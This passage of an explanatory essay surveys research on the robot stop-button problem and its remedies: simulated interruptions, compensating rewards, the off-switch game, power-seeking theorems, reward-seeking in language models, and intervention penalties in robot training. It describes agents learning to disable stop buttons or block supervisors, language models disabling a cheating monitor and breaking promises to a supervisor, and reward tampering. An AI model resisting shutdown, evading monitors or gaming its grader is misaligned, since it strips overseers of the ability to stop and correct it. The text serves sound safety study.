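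Riedl and Harrison then moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for steps away from the blue cell. The weaker version now disabled the button every time and earned 9,970 points. That corresponds to 997 steps in the blue cell, so the detour can hardly have lowered its score, and even a small remaining loss from being stopped was enough to make the detour worthwhile. The full method still left the button alone. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that it always will, and they tested it on a grid that has only one source of reward and is trivial to simulate exactly.

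### How good does the simulation have to be?

Riedl and Harrison describe the robot as believing that nobody has interrupted it, but a Q-learner doesn't need to be fooled in this sense. Suppose it can always tell simulated images from real ones. Its table will then have separate entries for simulated situations, but if those entries are as high as the real ones, a stop still doesn't reduce the reward it expects. The robot has to earn as much reward in the simulation as in reality. Appearance matters because a policy trained on real images may work badly on slightly different ones.

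The simulation's physics matters for the same reason. If the task is harder in the simulation, the robot loses reward when someone presses the button. Riedl and Harrison warn that if the task is easier, the robot may learn to get itself stopped. In their grid, if the simulation gave 1 percent less reward than reality, the agent would lose about 26 points over 263 steps. It would lose only 22 by disabling the button, so that error would be enough to bring back its motive to do so.

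A physical robot might not notice such an error. Suppose the robot from earlier, which someone stops for ten minutes in an eight-hour day, earns 5 percent less in the simulation. It loses the equivalent of 30 seconds of work a day. A one-minute detour to disable the button would save as much time as it took within two days, but if the robot's output varies by 10 percent from day to day, a learner that compared whole days would need more than 200 years to detect the difference. An imperfect simulation could therefore work well against blind trial and error. It offers much less protection against a robot that can plan, or one whose pretrained model already contains the fact that stops reduce working time.

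A job that can be finished causes a different problem, which the grid world doesn't have. Suppose the robot has 30 blocks to stack, and the operator stops it after ten. It stacks the other 20 in the simulation, for 200 points. When it returns, those 20 blocks are still on the real floor, and it can earn another 200 points by stacking them. If it has time to finish, the stop has raised its total from 300 points to 500. To prevent this, the designers would have to cancel the simulated points for any block the robot later stacks for real, without making the stop look like a loss.

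The simulation must also account for whatever made the operator press the button. If a child has just walked in and the simulation leaves the child out, the robot sees the child vanish and then earns points for completing the reach that the operator stopped.

In 2017, Riedl and Harrison expected that robots would soon be unable to distinguish computer graphics from the real world. They planned to scan the workplace in advance and render it with a game engine. Simulators are now good enough to train on, as *SimpleVLA-RL* showed, though its robots still failed in most real attempts. World models can generate the next camera images directly, but they are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is when people tend to stop a robot. The simulation would have to match the live scene closely enough to take over at any moment and keep the robot's reward about the same. That seems achievable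 for a fixed arm that stacks rigid boxes in a closed cell, but probably not yet in a kitchen with people, cloth and liquids.

The remedy is meant for robots with excellent vision and general manipulation skills, but those abilities make it harder to apply. Better vision gives a policy more details to depend on, and a wider range of tasks means the designers must reproduce more physics. The same skills might let the robot open a panel and inspect or rewire the circuits behind the switch, and Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee against that. If the robot uses a model pretrained on research papers, its training data may also include a description of the switch.

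### Paying the robot for lost time

Stuart Armstrong had already considered a related trick, making an AI believe that nobody will ever press its button. He rejects it in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), partly because false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. He would instead change what the AI values, an idea that goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which an overseer keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people.

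The robot gets a payment that makes up for the stop. According to the post *indifference and compensatory rewards*, the right amount is

$$V(R_0|\pi_0) - V(R_1|\pi_1)$$

Here $R_0$ and $\pi_0$ are the robot's reward function and policy before the change, $R_1$ and $\pi_1$ are those after it, and *V* is the robot's estimate of the reward to come. If the block-stacker estimates that it will earn 180 more points without a freeze and 80 with one, it receives 100 extra points. For an off-policy learner, the difference is zero and an override requires no extra reward, because the reward function stays the same and the override doesn't affect the learner's estimates.

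In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in a simple model that an agent given compensating rewards of this kind will not give up any reward to change the chance that the button is pressed. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017).

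The main objection is that such an agent also has no reason to keep its button working. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't go to even slight trouble to make the machines halt when someone presses the button, because it expects full compensation either way.

The payments can also make pressing the button attractive. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it gets 5 on average if it only watches. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. Since the payment makes a press worth as much as the average unpressed outcome, the agent gets 10 after tails too.

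Soares and colleagues suggest that a different comparison might fix this. Armstrong's paper contains one, in which a chance event on the wire can block the stop signal. The agent values a world where the signal gets through as much as an otherwise identical world where it doesn't. After tails, both worlds are worth 0, so the arm gains nothing. The agent's lack of incentive to maintain the button is harder to fix, and Armstrong accepts that designers would need further measures.

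Riedl and Harrison raise a more practical objection. Designers would have to get the amount of reward right and credit it to the right states, or disabling the button might still have the highest value.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes letting the robot refuse any stop without penalty, rather than compensating it separately for stops. When the robot chooses an action, it immediately receives the reward it could expect from that action if it refused all stops, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Later rewards don't count. In the off-switch world described earlier, the direct route earned 42 points and the detour to the button earned 38. With a bonus of 1, the direct route would earn 42 points if the robot refused stops and 43 if it accepted them, while the detour would earn at most 39. The robot should therefore take the direct route and let people stop it.

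Hudson trained agents in a version of that world with two kinds of stop, one that the agent should accept and one that it should disable. Agents trained with his method usually accepted the first and disabled the second. Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, even when the designers added a bonus for being stopped or forced the agent to accept the proper stops. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it detected that they planned to cheat. When the prompt simply told them to pass the tests and said that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 percent of runs. When the prompt described the modified goal, they disabled it in 1 percent.

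The method relies on good predictions of what would follow a refusal, and it discourages sabotage only when sabotage costs something.

### A press that tells the robot something

Another approach gives the robot a reason to keep its stop button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

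Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 8 on average if the person knows which case it is and stops only the harmful action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

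If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, however, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below about 43 percent. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below about 3 percent. If it is completely sure, any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to bypass the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where a robot facing an imperfect person leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

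Designers would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But it also means that a robot may defer less as it becomes more confident, even when its confidence is misplaced. A robot made to underestimate what it knows is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

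The main objection is that Riedl's robot isn't playing this game. Hudson points out that the result assumes an AI that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The block-stacker's reward is 10 points a block, and pressing the stop button gives it no reason to doubt that number. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it their actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide alone.

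Better sensors can also weaken the motive to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that can run a piece of code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

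| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which averages 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and waits only with code for the new system. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it fully shares, because it has information that the user lacks. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less often.

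A robot that sees better than its operator will often have such private information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this game but ranks several safety goals strictly above the task, including leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. An agent with that ranking wouldn't disable its off switch to do better on the task, even when it knew more than its operator.

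## Do trained robots pursue reward at all?

Changing a robot's reward makes it safer only if the trained robot pursues that reward. The danger also depends on this, because a robot that doesn't pursue reward won't disable its stop button to get more of it.

Researchers who say that a robot "maximises reward" may mean one of three things. The first is only that training strengthened whatever behaviour preceded reward. The second is that the finished policy earns as much reward as any policy could, even in situations that never came up in training. The third is that the policy represents reward internally and chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward. The second and third can occur separately, since a table of well-chosen moves could earn the most reward possible without representing reward, and a poor planner could pursue reward but earn little.

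Large networks usually learn from reward by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. A simple version is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(G-\bar{G})\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a|s)$$

Here *w* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *G* for the return of one run and $\bar{G}$ for the average return. The last factor is the direction of change in *w* that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or predict it.

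Suppose a block-stacker goes through 1,000 training runs. In 999 of them, someone freezes it and it earns 200 points. In the remaining run, it happens to shut the workshop door first and earns 290. The average is 200.09, so training gives the actions in that run a weight of about +90 and those in each of the other runs about −0.09. The update makes shutting the door more likely. After enough of these updates, the robot shuts the door out of habit, whether or not anything inside it represents reward. If it had never shut the door in training, every run would have earned 200 points, every weight would have been zero, and it would have learned nothing about the door.

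If a robot has already blocked its button in training and earned more reward as a result, Riedl's argument needs only the claim that training strengthens rewarded behaviour. If the robot has never done this, either its policy must be close to optimal in situations it never trained in, or it must plan towards something that a stop would take away. That could be a goal other than reward. For example, a robot that plans to have as many stacked blocks as possible would end up with fewer if someone froze it.

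### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. In one of his examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the AI later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. It might even avoid the button, for reasons similar to those people have for avoiding addictive drugs, if it foresees that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of picking up trash.

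Turner also rejects the idea that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, which had been optimal throughout training but no longer was.

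The proofs that some learners eventually find the best policy assume that the learner explores forever. Turner points out that a real robot exploring this way would soon destroy itself.

Turner's claim covers policy-gradient methods, and some reply that other methods work differently. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A planner that predicts the reward of several possible futures and picks the one with the highest does pursue reward, because its designers built it to.

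Another reply is that a model pretrained on human text has read about reward before it first receives any, so training can strengthen any reasoning about reward that it already does. Turner had reasoned that reward would have to become an agent's goal early in training, before the agent could know what reward was. He has accepted the reply and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task.

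Even if Turner is right, the stop button remains a problem. A robot that wants the trash put away can't do it while switched off, and it can recognize this without caring about reward. His objection is much stronger against the prediction that robots will tamper with their reward than against Riedl's prediction. If a robot has never encountered its stop button, whether it plans at all matters more than whether it plans for reward.

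### When the signal itself might be the goal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that must infer its goal from its rewards. Suppose a camera counts stacked blocks and sends the robot 10 points for each. The robot might conclude that its goal is to stack blocks or to make the camera send points. Every ordinary training run fits both conclusions. The robot could test them by holding a photograph of a stack in front of the camera. If the points arrive, the result supports the second conclusion and counts against the first. Cohen and colleagues write that no observation can refute the idea that the goal was for the reward to be sent. An agent that settled on this idea would have a reason to take control of the camera, and then to keep people from taking it back or switching the agent off.

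For this to happen, the agent must form such hypotheses and plan around them, must not start with a strong bias towards the intended goal, and must be able to test the difference without giving up much. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* describes two further assumptions about the agent's power. It must have a rich enough set of actions, which internet access might provide, and it must be able to beat its human opponents whenever winning is possible.

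A policy that consists of trained habits doesn't meet the planning assumption. The assumption about bias is harder to judge for a pretrained model, because its training data includes a great deal about what people want from their machines but also about reward. How easily an agent can run the test depends on its workplace. It was easy in REALab, where agents could bump into the blocks that represented their reward. An arm bolted to a table can't stop a person from cutting its power at the wall. The argument therefore has little bearing on today's factory robots. It concerns far more capable agents, for which the assumptions are harder to dismiss.

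Designers can also try to make the assumptions false. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can do this. He and his co-authors discuss several ways, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and agents that avoid risk, but have concerns about all of them. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes that an agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it scores the resulting future by the old one. But it would still stack fewer blocks if someone stopped it, so it would have the same motive to disable the button.

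### Counting the goals that favour staying on

A series of theorems concerns whether agents would tend to avoid shutdown whatever their goals were. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as roughly how much reward it could collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down for good is stuck in one state and earns an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there picks the better one, which earns an average of 2/3 per step. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that stays on has more states to choose from and therefore more power.

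They also prove a result that doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. If any reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, then under certain symmetries, the shuffled functions that favour the action that keeps more options open are at least as numerous as those that favour the alternative. For example, a very patient agent might be able to shut down or settle in one of two other states, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 assigned among the three. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments. With 99 other states and 100 different rewards, shutting down would be best in only one assignment out of 100.

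These are theorems about the best policies for given rewards. Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend the theory to learned policies, and Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind took a step in that direction. They assume that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. The agent then enters a new situation in which one action shuts it down, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training.

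Suppose the learned goal gives 5 points for being shut down and 1 point for some state the agent can return to repeatedly. Training provided no evidence about either number, so a goal with the two numbers swapped is equally likely. Under the swapped goal, a patient agent stays on, because it can collect the 5 points many times but can collect the point for shutdown only once. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible goals favour staying on. With nine such states, that is 90 percent.

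Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions as simplifications that they would like others to relax. The assumption about never returning to familiar states doesn't fit Riedl's robot, which would block the door and go straight back to stacking blocks. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but we hardly need it there. If the robot has learned to value stacked blocks and can plan, we can use simple arithmetic to work out when blocking the door is worthwhile.

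Thorstad objects mainly to the random choice of goals. Modern AI systems, Thorstad argues, carry over what they have learned to new situations that resemble old ones, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and listing ten more bad things they could do with the snake doesn't make them more likely to do one.

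Another objection is to the counting itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If one replies that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original result about shutdown depends on that number too.

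These objections seem right about forecasting from the theorems, but they don't show that training makes robots safe. Generalisation can also work against the operator, since a robot that has learned to move obstacles out of its way may treat a person heading for the button as another obstacle. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is sympathetic to the theorems, says that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question.

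### LeCun's brakes

In a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun argued that a wish to survive is much weaker when it is only a means to another goal than when it is built in. He pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but don't live in groups and show no urge to dominate. The coffee robot would also have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee.

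He thought designers would add safeguard terms to the objective, just as car makers fit brakes. If the safeguards were incomplete, people could revise the objective, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. He expected this to be easier than changing people's behaviour, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

Russell's coffee robot protected itself without a built-in survival drive. He thought the Facebook example also supported his side, because skilled engineers had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective and found out only afterwards. Richard Mallah added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release systems before getting them right. Russell wanted designers to give up fixed objectives and build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

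LeCun is right that a safeguard can outweigh the motive to stay on, as a large enough penalty would have done in the grid world. His comparison with brakes is weaker, because a car doesn't learn from being stopped. His plan to revise the objective later also depends on people still having access to the machine. Facebook's engineers had access to theirs, but a robot that has learned to keep people away from its stop button may also keep them away from its software.

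Another of LeCun's arguments bears more directly on Riedl's robot. He said that almost all AI systems are trained in advance and then "execute the task with no regards to the objective".

### When learning stops before the work begins

A robot can't learn to disable its stop button by trial and error if designers stop updating its network before putting it to work. Riedl and Harrison demonstrated this with an agent whose interruptions began only after training.

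A fixed policy also keeps whatever it learned before. Suppose a robot practises in a simulation where people often press its stop button, and it learns to disable the button first. If its policy is then fixed, it will keep doing so in a real workshop, even if nobody there ever presses the button and disabling it only wastes time. Further training might have removed the habit. Ending training early therefore protects the operator only if the robot hasn't already learned to disable the button.

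A fixed network can still produce new behaviour. A chess program with a fixed network finds moves that nobody has played, because it searches ahead. A robot with a fixed world model or language model can also plan something it has never tried. The system in *WB-RSI* improved with practice although its networks stayed the same. LeCun's claim that systems trained in advance had no way to depart spontaneously from their original behaviour was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but not of these.

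Good behaviour in a fixed planner can also be fragile. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies how easily an agent that doesn't resist shutdown could start to resist it. Suppose a robot that plans to stack as many blocks as possible expects to lose 30 working steps to interruptions, and disabling the button would take 40. It leaves the button alone. If someone moves the button so that disabling it takes only 20 steps, the robot has a reason to do so, although its network hasn't changed. A robot that acts purely from habit has no such threshold, but its behaviour in an unfamiliar layout is harder to predict.

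### Models that track their grader

Evidence has begun to appear on whether training with reward produces models that represent reward and act on it. This is hard to test because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever scores well behave identically when the scoring is right. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to tell the two apart in language models (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

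They changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, and never show a model acting on either. If a model follows its grader, each copy should shift toward the behavior its documents say the grader rewards.

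Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish its programming task without it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
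|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A fixed habit of finishing tasks wouldn't explain this, because it would lead both copies to break the promise about equally often. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also used preferences unrelated to honesty or success, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding test, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users, leadership and European law, its behaviour changed much less during training. Training a model to cheat on coding tests had an even larger effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

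Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easier to cheat in differently from those that are harder. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is close to direct evidence that a policy can represent what its grader rewards and use that to choose its actions.

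This falls short of what Turner said wouldn't happen, which was a reward-seeker reliably choosing reward over finishing the task. The o3 model that broke its promise did so to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. Their evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. None of the models controlled a robot.

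Still, the results make it harder to argue that reward produces only habits. If a model like the late version of o3 controlled a robot and believed that its grader counted only finished work, it could have a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody had interrupted it in training. If it believed that the grader penalized interference with the button, it would probably leave the button alone, at least while it thought a grader was checking.

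## How are today's robots trained and stopped?

Most robots that run on large neural networks have learned their jobs mainly by copying people. An operator steers the robot through a task many times while it records its camera images and joint positions. Training then adjusts the network until it predicts the operator's next movement. This training uses no reward, so the robot loses none when someone halts it.

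After a vision-language-action model has learned to copy demonstrations from many kinds of robot, the default next step is to train it on more demonstrations from the robot it will control, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Improving only this step raised one model's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 76.5 to 97.1 percent.

A robot that only copies demonstrations can at best match them. Its small errors also add up, because they lead to situations that no demonstration covered. Developers therefore add training with reward, often in simulation. Le Fil Robotique's *Passage à l'échelle de l'apprentissage par renforcement VLA sim-vers-réel* (2026) reports on a method that generates 3D scenes for simulated training, to replace expensive recordings from real robots. Since late 2025, developers have also trained large models with reward on physical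 robots, with people stepping in when something goes wrong.

### Which robots keep learning?

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a training method called RECAP in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Each cycle begins with the robot attempting a task, such as making espresso or folding laundry. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert may take over the controls to correct a mistake. A separate network, the value function, then learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The robot's own network trains on the same recordings, with each action labeled "positive" or "negative" depending on whether it went better than a set standard. When the robot goes back to work, it receives the "positive" label as an input and produces the kind of action that usually went with that label.

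The value function identifies mistakes whose effects appear only later. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot fails to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked up the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. The predicted outcome gets worse at the moment of the bad grasp, so the method identifies the grasp as the mistake. The method could also credit a robot for shutting a door if that prevented an interruption later in the same attempt. But it scores each attempt separately, and an attempt lasts only minutes, so a robot would get no credit for preventing an interruption hours later.

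RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. It didn't learn during those hours, because the developers retrain the network only between batches of attempts.

A later method from the same company does update a network while the robot practises. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that edits the movements of a large, fixed one and updates hundreds of times a second. With 15 minutes of practice data, a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable, and half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration. The training keeps the robot close to its original movements and covers only the most delicate stage of a task, so the robot has little chance to discover a detour to a door. The company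 still describes its models as getting closer to learning directly on the job.

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot connected 16 two-armed robots to a central computer while they restocked shelves, brewed tea and mixed cocktails (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Learning while Deploying*, 2026). The robots sent in their recordings, and the computer sent back an updated policy after every 50 training steps. Four hours of this produced about 60 hours of robot experience. The average score on the longer tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model that had only copied demonstrations. The system builds on *SOP* (2026), which describes how a fleet exchanges experience and updated models with a learner in the cloud. In October 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* reported on a method by which 96 real robots learn mainly from one another's successes.

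Some robots improve by accumulating software. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes AI agents, running on models such as GPT-6 Astra, that write programs for a robot, watch the results and revise the programs. The agents keep a memory and a library of skills that have worked, and they succeeded in 91.1 percent of attempts at eight real-world tasks.

These are mostly developers' own experiments. Customers of Physical Intelligence, whose service opened for testing in October 2026, upload their data, fine-tune a model and then run it from the cloud. At least one start-up, Reimagine Robotics, sells something closer to a robot that learns at work. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), workers can show the company's robots a task, watch them try it and correct them on the spot.

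A model can also learn from interruptions when developers train its next version. When Physical Intelligence added data from a partner's laundry-folding robots to its pretraining, the number of interventions per load fell by half. Each robot's policy was fixed while it worked, but the next policy learned from more data collected on the job. Most robots in use therefore can't learn by trial and error to disable a stop button during a shift, but later versions could learn to do so if developers trained them with a reward that penalized interruptions.

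### Penalising the step before a takeover

Robot researchers call it an *intervention* when a person watching a robot takes over its controls, usually with a 3D mouse. An intervention is one kind of interruption, and training methods differ greatly in how they score it.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) used human interventions as the only source of reward. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step. They reasoned that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a self-driving car should learn to avoid situations where the driver has to brake, rather than learn to brake hard at the last moment.

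After about 20 minutes, a real arm trained this way had learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in every test attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95 percent of attempts. Luo and colleagues also cite a navigation robot from 2020 that learned to predict where its user would halt it and then avoided those places. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to do the same by accident.

Whether the penalty teaches a robot to work better or to avoid intervention depends mainly on why people step in. In one simulation, a robot hand had to turn a pen. When the simulated supervisor stepped in mostly at bad actions, the trained hand scored 78 on average. When the supervisor stepped in at random, it scored 35, because the penalties were then unrelated to how well the hand was working.

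The stop-button presses in Riedl and Harrison's grid don't depend on how well the agent works, so it can't reduce them by working better. The same is true of a robot that people stop because it is raining, a child has come in or the shop is closing. A penalty for such stops would give the robot a reason to avoid them and teach it nothing useful about its job.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far their robot's policy can fall short of the best one. They assume that the supervisor steps in with a high probability, such as 0.95, when the robot's action is clearly worse than the supervisor's own, and otherwise with the remaining probability, 0.05. In their model, the robot can't stop the supervisor from taking control, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that prevents this.

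Suppose that a robot could do so. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that works well forever still expects penalties worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, because the supervisor sometimes steps in by mistake. If blocking the supervisor takes three steps, and the supervisor objects to each with a probability of 0.95 but fails to prevent it, the expected penalty is

$$0.95 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2) \approx 2.8$$

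Once the robot has blocked the supervisor, it gets no more penalties, so blocking is better for it. If the supervisor never stepped in by mistake, good work would bring no penalties and the robot would gain nothing by blocking.

### A smaller penalty with a cap

Recent methods combine the penalty with a reward for the task. At Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained an arm to insert pegs and route cables. A success is worth 10 points and a failure −2. If a person takes over just after step *t*, the reward *i* steps earlier becomes

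$$\tilde{r}_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^i$$

for *i* = 0, 1 and 2. The three steps before the takeover therefore lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so the penalties can't add up to more than 0.196 points.

That is too little to justify much of a detour. The robot takes seven actions a second with a discount factor of 0.97, and a successful attempt at the easiest task takes about 2.7 seconds, or 19 actions. Delaying the success by two actions would reduce its discounted value by about 0.33 points, so avoiding the penalties would be worth a delay of only one action, or a seventh of a second. The operator also helps the robot by stepping in when an attempt is about to fail.

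The small penalty still improved the robot's work. With it, the robot reached 100 percent success on the easiest task in 8 minutes. Without it, the robot reached 92 percent after 30 minutes and needed help throughout.

Fewer interventions could mean that a robot works better or that it has become harder to interrupt. Success also rose in these experiments, so the natural explanation is that the robots worked better. But they also had little opportunity to avoid interruption. Iavorskaia and colleagues mounted the arm's main cameras on its gripper, and in one version of the cable task the robot couldn't see the obstacle it was routing the cable around. The experiments measured success, speed and the amount of human help, none of which would directly reveal an attempt to avoid the operator.

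Developers increasingly treat a low intervention rate as a goal in itself. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer human interventions than an established method and an 8.6 percent higher success rate. *BEE* (2026), which uses corrections to limit how far the robot strays from what a person would do, reports the lowest intervention rate on all its real tasks. Both papers also report success rates, which helps, but a robot that finished its task while keeping people away from the controls would do well on both measures. This risk is small for a robot on a laboratory table and would be larger for a mobile robot that sees the whole room.

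### When help looks like a reward

Many current methods don't penalise interventions. Amin and colleagues label a person's corrections as good actions for the robot to copy. Wang and colleagues store them as ordinary experience, and the only reward is 1 point for completing the task. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a marker records whether the person or the robot acted, but the reward is the same either way.

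Wang and colleagues also record the corrective action that the robot carried out, which Q-learning needs to ignore overrides. Updates that looked further ahead worked less well, possibly because they mixed the robot's decisions with the operator's, so while the robots work, each update looks only one short sequence of movements ahead. Leike and colleagues had made a similar change to keep their agent from learning to avoid interruptions.

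With these scoring rules, a robot may come to rely on the operator. If someone always corrects a bad grip on a shirt within seconds, the shirt is finished almost as soon as it would have been with a good grip, so the mistake looks less serious than it is.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, met a stronger version of this problem when they gave the robot a bonus for every step under human control, to make it explore more of what people had shown it. Ordinary learning passes that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, when the robot was failing. If each step under human control earns 0.5 points, a 20-step takeover is worth about 9.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, while finishing the task is worth 1. The robot would get more reward by getting stuck and waiting for help. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way did get stuck.

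Their remedy uses two value estimates. One counts only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for the value of all later steps. The bonus can then make a human correction more attractive without doing the same for the mistake that preceded it. On two difficult two-armed tasks, this method succeeded 50 and 70 percent of the time, compared with 0 and 30 percent for the best alternative, and it used less human help.

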